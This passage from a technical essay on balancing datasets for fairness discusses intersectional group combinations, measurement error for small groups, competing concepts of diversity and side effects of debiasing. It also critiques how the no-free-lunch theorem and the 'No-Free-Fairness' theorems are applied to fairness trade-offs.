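Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, faced the same bottleneck when they wanted to balance age against the fraud label in a synthetic dataset modelled on real bank fraud. The training portion has 900,000 records, but only 1,332 are fraud cases involving people aged 50 or over. Making all four combinations of age group and fraud label equal in size therefore leaves 5,328 records, or 0.6% of the training data.

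When trained on all the records, three of the four standard models found almost no fraud. After joint balancing, all four found between 72% and 77% of it. But the reported accuracy of 76% and precision of 77% for logistic regression imply that about half of the test records were fraudulent. The paper describes a test set with the original fraud rate of 1.1%, and at that rate only about 3% of the cases the model flagged would be fraudulent. Balancing age as well as the fraud label added little. Compared with balancing the label alone, it slightly lowered a standard measure of predictive quality for all four models, and it made the flags more even between age groups for only two. Yalcin and colleagues recommend searching for the proportions that give the best compromise between fairness and accuracy, instead of assuming that equal shares are best.

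### How combinations multiply

Each yes/no attribute doubles the number of combinations. Ten such attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 photographs would have fewer than ten per combination on average. Attributes with more than two values make the number grow faster.

*Vectra* (2026), a dataset for judging how well software translates the text inside shopping images, gives every image one of three scores on each of 14 aspects. That makes 42 pairs of aspect and score, but 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 possible combinations of scores across all 14 aspects. *Vectra* balances the 42 pairs by adding newly generated examples for the rarest quarter of them and removing examples from the most common quarter, starting with images whose scores are common on every aspect.

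This is marginal balance, and it can conceal large gaps. In the pool, 10 day and 90 night photographs from X with 90 day and 10 night photographs from Y give equal regions and equal times, but only 5% of the images show Y at night. Checking pairs of attributes catches this, but pairs can conceal gaps of their own. Consider 100 photographs of people, with 25 in each of these combinations:

- men in region X by day
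- women in region X at night
- women in region Y by day
- men in region Y at night

No two of region, time of day and sex are related, so the dataset passes every check on two attributes. But it has no women in region X by day and lacks three other combinations of the three attributes.

Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, studied this problem in image search, where combinations of attributes soon outnumber the results on a page. They measure the largest gap between a selection and a reference population over a chosen set of checks:

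gap = max over checks *c* of | average of *c* in the selection − average of *c* in the reference population |

A check can be as simple as "is this from region Y?", which averages 0.5 in a set with equal regions. If the reference population has equal shares of all four combinations of region and time, the selection where 5% of images show Y at night has a gap of zero when the checks cover only region and time separately. Adding the check "is this from Y at night?" raises the gap to |0.05 − 0.25| = 0.20.

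The checks can be a family of rules, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, which avoids counting every combination. The measure can still miss a difference that no rule in the family describes. It also depends on the reference population, and Oesterling and colleagues note that any bias in that population will carry over to the selection. Finding the selection that best matches target shares on several attributes at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

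### What small groups do to measurement

A dataset for testing a model needs enough people from each group to measure the model's accuracy on that group. If the model has accuracy *a* on a group with *n* test images, the measured accuracy has a standard error, or typical error from chance, of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, the model is 90% accurate on both groups, and the curator can collect 1,000 test images.

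| Test images, minority / majority | Minority | Majority | Whole population | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 3.0 points | 1.0 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 500 / 500 | 1.3 points | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Making the groups equal in size more than halves the minority's standard error but raises the overall one by about a quarter. The overall figure in the second row weights the majority's result nine times as heavily as the minority's, to match the population. If the model were better in one group than in the other, a plain average of the 1,000 results would not estimate its performance across the population.

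Equal groups are the better choice here for a curator who wants to detect unfairness. A true gap of five points would be less than two standard errors in the proportional test set, which makes it easy to mistake for chance. In the equal test set, the same gap would be more than two and a half standard errors.

The benefit shrinks as the number of groups grows. Six yes/no attributes create 64 combinations, so 1,000 images provide about 16 for each, and the standard error of each group's accuracy rises to 7.6 points. Even if the model were exactly 90% accurate in every group, about 12 groups would score 100%, and at least one group would have a two-in-three chance of scoring 69% or less. Someone comparing the best and worst groups could then report a 31-point gap even though the model is equally accurate for both.

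Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, examined 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only seven of those papers reported results for more than one kind of attribute. They recommend measures that use every group, since readers can infer little about the other groups from the difference between two. In American census data, for example, they compared the order of the groups' base rates with the order of their true positive rates. The orders were highly correlated even after training with fairness constraints, so the groups with the smallest share of positive labels also tended to have the largest share of positive cases missed.

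A common way to handle small groups in a dataset is to generate artificial members. Wang and colleagues object that this can be wrong even when it works technically, particularly for synthetic faces, which can have harmful historical parallels. They suggest borrowing information from related groups in narrow circumstances. For example, a model with few records of black women might learn some patterns from records of black men. This assumes that the two groups share those patterns, which the few available records may not be enough to confirm.

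### Equal shares or population shares?

So far the curator has wanted equal numbers from each region, but people who ask for diversity do not always mean this. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three concepts of diversity.

- **Egalitarian diversity** is greatest when every category has an equal share.
- **Representative diversity** is greatest when the shares match those of a reference population.
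- **Normic diversity** is greatest when few members belong to the category that people treat as the norm.

Their example is a Sikh festival in Vancouver. The crowd has little egalitarian diversity of religion because nearly everyone is Sikh, but it has high normic diversity if Christianity is the Canadian norm. It could also have representative diversity if the reference population is North American Sikhs and the attribute is sect.

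Suppose region Y has 10% of the population the photographs are meant to cover, most existing datasets come from region X, and the pool is already fully representative. Adding photographs from Y makes the pool less representative but raises its egalitarian diversity until Y accounts for half of the photographs. After that, egalitarian diversity falls while normic diversity keeps rising, and a dataset entirely from Y would have the most normic diversity and the least egalitarian diversity possible. Two curators who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether the same change made a dataset more or less diverse.

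Egalitarian and representative diversity coincide when two groups are of equal size, so debates about men and women often overlook the difference. They differ when groups make up unequal shares of the reference population, as in a search for pictures of chief executives. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that women made up 10% of the top 100 results in Google's image search but 28% of American chief executives. Representative diversity would require 28 women in every 100 results, and egalitarian diversity would require 50. Representative diversity also depends on which population is used for comparison. Steel and colleagues point out that an engineering department could have the same share of women as the pool of new engineering PhDs but a far smaller share than the undergraduate population.

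Representative shares suit a body that speaks for the public, and equal shares suit a search for a wide range of ideas. A normic concept suits an effort to include people whom a field has shut out. Steel and colleagues also describe mixtures of these concepts. For example, organisers of a citizens' panel in Australia might want the proportion of Aboriginal people to be higher on the panel than in the country, because a strictly proportional panel could have almost none.

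A mixture can also be best for training a model. Rolf and colleagues assume that the loss (average error) in group *g* falls with the number of training examples in a regular way:

loss in group *g* ≈ σ² × *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ² × *n*^(−*q*) + δ

Here *n*_g is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, the second shrinks with data from anyone, and δ is the loss that remains however much data there are. Since the total is fixed, only the first term depends on the shares. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, minimising the average loss over the population means giving each group a share of the data proportional to

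(γ_g × σ²)^(1/(*p* + 1))

With *p* = 1 and the same σ in every group, this is proportional to the square root of the population share. For groups that make up 10% and 90% of the population, the square roots are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority should supply 0.316/1.265 = 25% of the data. The next table gives the part of the loss that depends on the shares, where 1 is the value for a group that supplied the whole dataset.

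| Minority's share of the data | Minority's loss | Majority's loss | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the population | 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Proportional and equal shares produce the same average loss, but the minority's loss is five times as high with proportional shares as with equal ones. Even a curator who cares only about average loss should give the minority more than its population share, because the first examples from a small group reduce that loss more than additional examples from a large group.

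The team tested the idea on five datasets. As in the table, the average loss across the population changed little over a wide middle range of shares, while the losses of individual groups could vary considerably. The average rose sharply only at the extremes, such as when images from patients aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth of a skin-lesion dataset. Giving the smaller group's examples more weight during training sometimes helped, mostly when that group was very small, but it helped less than collecting a better mix of data.

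The formula is hard to apply precisely because its constants have to be estimated from data. Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews in each of two genres, then used the estimates to choose the shares that should give the lowest loss in the worse-off genre. Their recommended datasets did better on average than equal or proportional ones. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

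### Balancing pictures from the web

Datasets of captioned pictures can have billions of examples, but the number of attributes to balance is also very large. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to match images with text, most of them on a billion pairs. Their method gives every pair a chance *q* of staying in the dataset. For each group *k* and label *r*, it tries to satisfy

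| average of *q* × (*sₖ* − π*ₖ*) × *yᵣ* | ≤ ε

where *sₖ* is 1 if the pair shows group *k* and 0 otherwise, *yᵣ* is 1 if the label applies and 0 otherwise, π*ₖ* is the group's target share, and ε is a small tolerance. If the target for men is a half and the label is "pilot", the condition requires about half of the pilots in the final dataset to be men. Each new label adds one condition per group, so the conditions grow by addition instead of multiplication. The price is that the method doesn't balance combinations of labels.

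In one version of the data, the team balanced gender overall and removed its correlation with occupations. They worried that a model might still connect pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and other pictures show machines with men. So in a second version, they also removed the correlation between gender and a list of other things, such as computers and briefcases.

The extra conditions made models less inclined to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures unrelated to gender, but the link between gender and occupation was stronger than when the team had balanced gender and occupations alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this link was stronger probably because the conditions competed, since the method treats them as penalties to minimise and can relax one to better meet another when it can't meet them all. That is consistent with the pool, where a set of 200 could have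 equal regions and keep the original split of day and night only if region and time of day were more strongly linked.

Balancing also removed about 10% of the pairs and unintentionally left fewer pictures of people in the data. Models trained on the balanced data became better at classifying objects, because the standard tests for this contain few people, and worse at matching pictures to captions in a collection where more than 40% of the pictures show people. The team balanced the data without losing quality on either kind of test when it used a newer type of model and first discarded pairs whose captions did not fit the pictures. The largest gender gap for any occupation fell from 39 to 30 points on one set of faces and from 38 to 34 on another.

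The order of the training data affected group shares. Switching to balanced data for only the last tenth of training was enough to change how readily a model favoured "man" over "woman". The association between gender and occupation depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A curator who supplies balanced data only for a final round of training should therefore expect it to change associations less than group shares.

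Filtering a dataset on one attribute can unintentionally shift another. Developers commonly keep only pictures with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on English picture-caption pairs with otherwise identical models trained on pairs from the whole world, with the captions translated into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion pairs, so more pictures from elsewhere meant fewer from English-language pages.

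| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, mostly Western pictures | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a picture in COCO, also mostly Western | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English filter reduced recognition most for objects in poorer households. The English-only model recognised 62% of objects in the highest-income homes and 30% in homes with monthly incomes below $200. Using worldwide data narrowed the gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4.

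A little worldwide data improved accuracy on landmarks with almost no loss on ImageNet, but the loss grew as the team sought more diversity. When the team mixed five parts English data with one part worldwide data, accuracy on landmarks rose from 43.8% to 46.4% and accuracy on ImageNet stayed almost the same, at 70.3%. Training on worldwide data first and finishing on English data also preserved the ImageNet score, but with a smaller gain on landmarks. The reverse order gave a worse compromise.

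A collection of pictures can be diverse in language without being diverse in content. Pouget and colleagues also used a collection with 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions, and found no significant difference between the models when the captions were in English. On inspection, most of the pictures from non-Western countries looked as if tourists had taken them, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars. The collection gave every region an equal share, but its pictures were not a typical sample of what people there see.

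### Side effects on other attributes

Balancing one attribute in generated images can disturb the balance of others. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used an existing method to reduce eight kinds of bias, one at a time, in generated pictures of 26 occupations. In more than 29% of cases, reducing one bias made another worse.

They predict these effects by comparing an attribute's distance from its target before and after equalising a different attribute:

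sensitivity = distance before − distance after

The scale runs from 0, an even spread, to 1, where every picture has the same value. In the pool, the distance for day and night is 2 × |0.54 − 0.5| = 0.08. Randomly choosing equal numbers of pictures from each region raises it to 2 × |0.70 − 0.5| = 0.40, so the sensitivity is −0.32, where a negative number means that the change made the spread less even.

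When the team varied the ethnicity of athletes, one generator's images became less diverse in gender, with a sensitivity of −0.40, because it drew most South Asian athletes as men. Other effects were helpful. Varying librarians' clothes also varied their expressions, because librarians in informal clothes looked happier. In *BiasConnect* (2025), an earlier paper on the measure, the best way to diversify salespeople's clothing was to diversify their ethnicity, which worked better than varying the clothes directly. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.65, so the predictions were useful but far from exact.

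In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods for making predictions fairer on five tables of personal records, each with two protected attributes. When a method aimed at one attribute, fairness for the other fell in 57.5% of cases on average. Random side effects would be harmful about half the time, so this is not far above chance, but 29% of all cases had a large harmful effect, which is more worrying. Treating both attributes together reduced accuracy only slightly more than treating one, but it had about twice the effect on the F1-score, a measure that gives more weight to rare outcomes. Chen and colleagues advise against correcting attributes one after another, because weights chosen for the second can undo those chosen for the first.

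*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives an exact condition for this kind of harm in a simple linear model. The classifier has one reliable clue to the label and several shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in the training data but may mislead elsewhere. Each clue has a strength, and the classifier is right when the clues pointing to the right answer have a greater total strength than those pointing to the wrong one. Removing a shortcut's correlation with the label sets its strength to zero.

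Suppose a classifier has to distinguish city cars from country cars. The car has a strength of 2, the background 3, and an object next to the car 2.5.

| Photograph | Original data | Background balanced | Background and object balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background misleads | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, right | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, right | 2, right |
| Object misleads | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, right | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong | 2, right |
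| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5, wrong | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong | 2, right |

Balancing the background makes the classifier fail on photographs with a misleading object. It had classified these correctly only because the background influenced the result more than the object did. In general, balancing a shortcut of strength *s* makes a correct result for a group wrong exactly when the shortcut was helping that group and the group's total was above zero but no more than *s*.

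The lowest total in the table rises with every step, from −3.5 to −0.5 and then to 2. Alavi proves that this always happens in the model, so accuracy in the worst-off group never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts. The developer doesn't need to remove them all, because the classifier is right for every group once the reliable clue is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the car had a strength of 2.6, balancing the background would have been enough.

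In simulations with up to five shortcuts, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy, and neural networks trained on images showed the predicted pattern. These results assume that the developer edits every training image, for example by giving it a random background. When the simulation edited only half of them, 35% of the predicted failures occurred. Incomplete balancing may therefore harm other groups less than the theory suggests, but it also leaves some of the original shortcut in place.

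### Which attributes are worth balancing?

A curator who can't balance everything could start with the attributes that affect a model's performance most. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of fixed size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The effect varied greatly. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its final training data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source.

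Neither a group's rarity nor its initial accuracy explained the difference. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally. For people with the same label, let ε be the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of internal representations. If ε is 0, the groups look identical to the final stage of the model. Alloula and colleagues prove that for two models that differ only in how developers trained this final stage,

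change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Each model's accuracy in the group is within ε of its overall accuracy, so if ε = 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, a different mix of groups could change a group's accuracy by at most two percentage points. This limit holds only if the groups have equal base rates or accuracy counts both labels equally. Otherwise, a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" could have the same overall accuracy but very different accuracies in a group where most people have the condition.

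The team applied the idea to two large radiology models. Patients' sex and ethnicity affected the models' internal representations less than the angle of the X-ray or the procedure did. As predicted, balancing the final training data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by angle or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by about three points. A curator of the pool could use a similar test to find out whether day and night matter to the intended model. If they don't, the 200 images with equal regions are a better choice than the 40 with everything balanced.

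The strength of a bias also matters. In an experiment with coloured digits, *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) compared balanced and random selections of 100 to 50,000 images. Balancing helped more when a larger share of each digit's images had the same colour.

Such tests depend on how the curator defines the groups. Alloula and colleagues caution that a model may be insensitive to the proportions of white and non-white patients but still depend on the mix of ethnic groups among the non-white patients. Wang and colleagues tried several levels of detail for Asian and Pacific Islander people in census data, from one broad group to separate ones such as Hmong and Cambodian, and found that different algorithms worked best with different levels. They recommend choosing the training groups by experiment but testing the finished model on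 every group labeled in the data. A curator who merges small groups to make balancing easier should therefore keep the detailed labels.

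## Does the no-free-lunch theorem describe these limits?

The curator who complained that fixing one kind of diversity makes another "go away" compared this trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved the theorem in the 1990s for supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples. For yes/no labels, it implies that every algorithm's error on unseen examples averages 50% if every possible way of labelling them counts equally. The theorem does not involve groups, fairness criteria or the cost of data.

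An example with only three kinds of patient shows why the theorem holds. A hospital knows that the first two kinds have a condition, but not whether the third does.

| Rule for the third kind | Prediction | If the third kind is sick | If the third kind is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known label | Sick | Right | Wrong |
| Reverse the last known label | Healthy | Wrong | Right |
| Always predict health | Healthy | Wrong | Right |

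Each rule is right in one of the two cases. This holds whatever labels the first two kinds of patient have, so every rule is right about the third kind in exactly four of the eight ways to label all three. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a larger example with eight kinds of oatmeal, six of which the learner has tasted. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which makes four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right in one case, only one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the remaining case.

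The result depends on how the hospital counts errors. If it also counted errors on the two kinds of patient it already knows about, a rule that repeated the known labels would have an average error of 1/6, and a rule that contradicted them would have an average error of 5/6. The result also requires the two kinds of mistake to be equally bad. If a false alarm counted as 1 and a missed case as 3, predicting sickness for the third kind of patient would give an average loss of 0.5, and predicting health would give 1.5.

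### Does the theorem make learning impossible?

Giving every labelling equal weight means assuming that known cases provide no information about new ones. Even after a million sick patients, the next kind of patient would still have a 50% chance of being healthy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this assumption, and that all algorithms would unsurprisingly be equally good in a world where learning is impossible.

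Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that doesn't need equal weights. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So no such algorithm is best everywhere, and each one works only where its built-in assumptions fit. But many standard methods also take a model from the user, which specifies the possible patterns, and they argue that we can justify these methods relative to that model.

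An assumption can make one prediction rule right more often than another. Suppose the three kinds of patient have low, medium and high blood pressure, and the hospital assumes that if one level causes the condition, every higher level does too. Only four of the eight labellings fit this assumption: nobody is sick, only the high group is, the top two groups are, or everybody is. Repeating the last known label, the medium group's, is right about the high group in three of these four labellings, and reversing it is right in one.

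Wolpert has always accepted that some algorithms work better in practice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes weighting all problems equally as a tool for proving results, not a belief about the world. An algorithm's average performance is the sum, over all possible problems, of its performance on each problem multiplied by that problem's probability, so an algorithm does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to arise. Observing only that real problems are not all equally likely doesn't identify the right algorithm, because it leaves open which problems are more likely.

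Cross-validation compares algorithms on held-out data and chooses the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert argues that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the one with the most errors works just as well. He concludes that even cross-validation needs an assumption about how the candidate algorithms relate to the problems they are used on, and that nobody has written this assumption down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that learning theory does justify cross-validation over its opposite, relative to the models the user supplies.

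Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, ask how much real data resemble the random labellings in the theorem. They measure the structure in data by the length of the shortest program that can reproduce the data. A list of 1,000 random yes/no labels takes about 1,000 bits to store, and no more than one such list in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Using trained neural networks, they compressed the labels of real datasets far more than would be likely if the labels were random. Networks designed for images even found structure in tables about subjects such as airline delays. They infer that real problems have enough in common for one flexible learner that prefers simple explanations to do well on many of them.

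That is good evidence against using the theorem to predict failure in practice, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. As Wolpert points out, a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely.

### Three claims under one name

In discussions of fair data, "no free lunch" can mean that no learning method is best for every task, that certain fairness criteria contradict each other, or that money and space used for one attribute can't be used for another. Only the claim about learning methods is Wolpert's theorem.

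| | Best method for every task | Contradictory criteria | Limited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must choose | A learning algorithm | A criterion for one population | The contents of one dataset |
| Where the difficulty comes from | Unseen cases could have any label | Base rates differ and prediction is imperfect | Some combinations of attributes are scarce |
| Does it depend on averaging over possible worlds? | Yes, in Wolpert's version | No | No |
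| Would more of the same data help? | Not with cases still unseen | No | Yes, if they include the scarce combinations |
| What removes it | A correct assumption about the task | Equal base rates or perfect prediction | Enough of the scarce data |

The analogy holds in that a curator cannot choose well without knowing the purpose of the data. Neither equal shares for each group nor shares that match the population suit every purpose, just as no algorithm is best for every task. Choosing between contradictory criteria also requires a reason from outside the data, such as a view about which errors matter most.

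However, the analogy is misleading about how to deal with contradictory criteria. Criteria such as calibration and equal average scores can conflict even when a developer knows everyone's true risk, so a better assumption about the world won't necessarily reconcile them. A good assumption can make a learning algorithm work well, and the structure that Goldblum and colleagues found makes good assumptions easier to find.

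### Does every gain have an equal cost?

The most misleading part of the analogy is the idea that every gain brings an equal loss. This is true in Wolpert's theorem, where all algorithms have the same total score over all problems. For example, repeating the last known label beats reversing it by three to one on the four labellings that fit the blood-pressure assumption, and loses by three to one on the other four.

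Curators and developers don't face a fixed total like this. The improved medical test harmed nobody, and a few more night photographs from region Y would have allowed a much larger balanced dataset. These improvements take effort or money, but they don't require an equal loss of fairness or diversity elsewhere.

Property taxes are a large-scale example. American counties tax homes according to their estimated value, and the estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used 26 million sales to test whether more accurate estimates would also be fairer, meaning that cheap and expensive homes would be valued at closer to the same proportion of their sale price. In 2,059 counties, they compared a model using three features of each property with one using every available feature. With the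 second model, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these.

The simple model may have been easy to beat, so the team also started from the counties' own valuations. Adding neighbourhood data from the census significantly changed both measures in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these and moved in opposite directions in nine. Because most counties didn't see significant changes in both measures, the experiment doesn't show that census data would help everywhere. Smith and colleagues warn that trade-offs could be more common where valuations are already close to the best achievable.

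Greater accuracy can still reduce fairness. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000, and two $500,000 homes at $450,000 and $550,000. The owner of the home valued at $550,000 appeals, and the county lowers the valuation to $500,000. The valuations are now more accurate, but the expensive homes are valued at an average of 95% of their price, down from 100%, while the cheap home is still valued at 120%. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

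This study's results show that a system can be far enough from its limits to improve in two respects at once. They don't weaken the proofs that group fairness criteria can conflict, because fairness in this study means proportional taxation, which perfect valuations would achieve.

In language models, attempts to reduce one bias sometimes make another worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting one kind of stereotype (race, religion, gender or profession). The model's score became significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on stereotypes that a method had not targeted. It did not become significantly worse in most of these checks, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that every intervention "comes with trade-offs".

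The score also multiplies coherence, meaning how often the model ranks a relevant sentence above an irrelevant one, by a measure of balance between stereotypes and their opposites. A model that is coherent in 90% of cases and ranks the stereotype higher in 60% scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If these figures fell to 75% and 56%, the score would fall to 75 × 44/50 = 66, even though the model had become less biased. Some of the harm that Chand and colleagues measured may therefore be lost coherence rather than new bias.

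The methods significantly improved the score for their intended target in only 20.6% of experiments, and most of the average changes were losses. If Wolpert's theorem described these experiments, gains elsewhere would have made up for the losses, but some methods made the models worse overall.

### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, presents three theorems as limits on fairness that don't depend on conflicts between criteria. They use one measure of disparity, the ratio

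ε = error among everyone else ÷ error in the group

A ratio of 1 means equal error, and a ratio below 1 means that the group fares worse than everyone else.

The first theorem concerns a group that is hard to predict. Suppose the group makes up 10% of people and no rule can bring its error rate below 20%, while the rate for everyone else can be as low as 5%. The best overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. If both groups must have the same error rate, that rate must be at least 20%. Among 1,000 people, the number of errors would rise from 65 to 200. All 135 additional errors would affect people outside the group, and nobody in the group would benefit.

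For a group with share *p* and lowest possible error *L*, the theorem states that

overall error ≥ ε × *L* if ε ≤ 1, and overall error ≥ ε × *L* × (1 − *p*) if ε > 1

In the proof, the overall error equals the group's error multiplied by *p* + (1 − *p*)ε. The group's error is at least *L*, and *p* + (1 − *p*)ε is at least ε when ε is 1 or less. When ε is greater than 1, the proof uses only (1 − *p*)ε. Keeping the whole expression gives a more exact answer, as the example shows.

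| Ratio ε | Group's error | Everyone else's error | Lowest overall error | Than's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 38% | 36% |

Than concludes that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair" when some error is unavoidable, but this doesn't follow. If the lowest possible error were 5% in both groups, a rule could reach it in both and be as accurate as possible and perfectly equal. The conflict requires one group to be harder to predict than the other. The conflict also depends on the recorded features. If better features reduced the group's lowest error from 20% to 10%, the best overall error would fall to 5.5%, and the lowest error rate both groups could share would fall to 10%.

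Than suggests that the framework also covers demographic parity and equalized odds, by treating selections or one type of error as the cost. But the first theorem applies only to a cost that even the best rule can't avoid. A rule can avoid selections and false positives by selecting nobody, or avoid false negatives by selecting everybody, so the theorem places no limit on any of these rates taken alone.

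The second theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists and asks what a learner can achieve with *n* examples. To prevent tiny errors from producing enormous ratios, Than replaces the group's error in the ratio with a floor *c*, between 0 and 1, whenever the error is smaller than *c*. The theorem states that for any learner, there is some population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. The proof constructs one:

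1. Give everyone in the group the label 0.
2. Divide everyone else into at least 2*n* equal parts, and toss a coin to choose one label for each part.
3. The *n* examples can reveal the labels of at most *n* parts. At least half of the parts remain unseen, and the learner will be wrong about half of those on average. Its expected error outside the group is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.
4. The group's error and the floor *c* are both at most 1. Dividing by either can't make the result smaller, so the expected ratio is also at least ¼.

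This bound does not establish any disparity, because equal error gives a ratio of 1, which is above 1/4. Than takes the bound to mean that no learner can consistently avoid unequal performance, but a learner that ignores the examples and tosses a coin for each person has an expected error of 50% in both groups of every population. Such a learner is useless, but its ratio is 1 with any floor up to 0.5, so it meets the theorem's condition.

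The proof does establish a limit on accuracy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem in which any learner that sees at most half of the possible cases has an expected error of at least 1/4 in some situation. Than's second theorem applies the same limit to people outside the group. A learner could well produce a disparity in this population because the group's labels are easy to learn. It might quickly discover that everyone in the group has the label 0 while still making many errors elsewhere. The proof works for a group of any size, so it doesn't depend on Than's explanation that small groups provide too few examples.

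Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. Than starts from a lower bound on the learner's worst-case overall error, (1 − *p*) × *c*/4, and lets *c* shrink slowly as the number of examples grows. But *c* is part of the disparity measure and doesn't affect the learner's overall error. Setting *c* = 1 shows that the worst-case error is at least (1 − *p*)/4 for any number of examples, which is 22.5% if the group is a tenth of the population. A smaller *c* weakens the bound without reducing any learner's error, so the calculation doesn't show that strict fairness requires more data.

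The third theorem repeats the first for a restricted set of models. Suppose that in a small group, a condition affects everyone with low or high blood pressure but no one in the middle range, and a third of the group falls into each range. A model with a single cut-off must misclassify at least a third of the group, however many records it learns from, while a model with two cut-offs can classify everyone correctly. More balanced data would not solve this problem, but a developer who tested each group separately could find it and choose a better model.

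### Data that nobody chose to collect

Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, offers a closer analogue of Wolpert's theorem for people who build datasets. The paper concerns data collected as a by-product of other activity, such as film ratings on a website, where a few people rate many films and most rate few. Developers usually hide some of the ratings, predict them, and use the error to estimate how well the system will work for everyone. Nickel asks whether that estimate can be trusted for the films people haven't rated.

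Unlike Wolpert, Nickel allows for structure in the world. Suppose each rating depends on two tastes, for action and for romance. A viewer who has rated nothing else gives 4 points to a film with one unit of each. The viewer might value action at 4 and romance at 0, or both at 2, or action at 0 and romance at 4. A film with one unit of action and no romance would then get a 4, 2 or 0, and the first rating isn't enough to tell which. A rating for the second film would determine both values.

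In general, if ratings depend on *k* such factors, every viewer and film must belong to a network in which each member has at least *k* ratings connecting it to other members. Nickel proves that otherwise no estimate of error from the collected data, even one that corrects for uneven sampling, is reliable for all combinations of viewers and films. The proof gives equal weight to every possibility that fits the data, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to equal weights still applies. The objection is weaker here because the assumed structure has already excluded many possibilities.

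Nickel tested the idea on MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings, by constructing 100 complete tables that fitted the observed ratings almost perfectly. The tables often differed widely in the ratings they filled in. The problem also affected some groups more than others. If preferences depended on 60 factors, 67% of the technicians in the data would have enough connected ratings for a valid test, compared with 14% of the homemakers. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tastes are equally complex.

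A developer could therefore report a low error for the whole system without knowing whether it worked for most homemakers. Collecting more ratings in the same way would mostly add ratings for people and films that already have many. Nickel recommends looking for ratings that bring poorly connected people and films into the network, which here means asking more homemakers about films that other people have rated.

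## How do the people who build datasets choose?

Finding missing records takes money, time and permission, and the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed often had to fit their idea of a fair dataset to what they could collect. Nearly all said that fairness depends on the field, the task and the culture. P2, who builds language datasets, gave the example of a South Asian country, where race "does not manifest like it manifests for America". A curator who used American categories there could balance groups that matter little while missing the ones that matter most.

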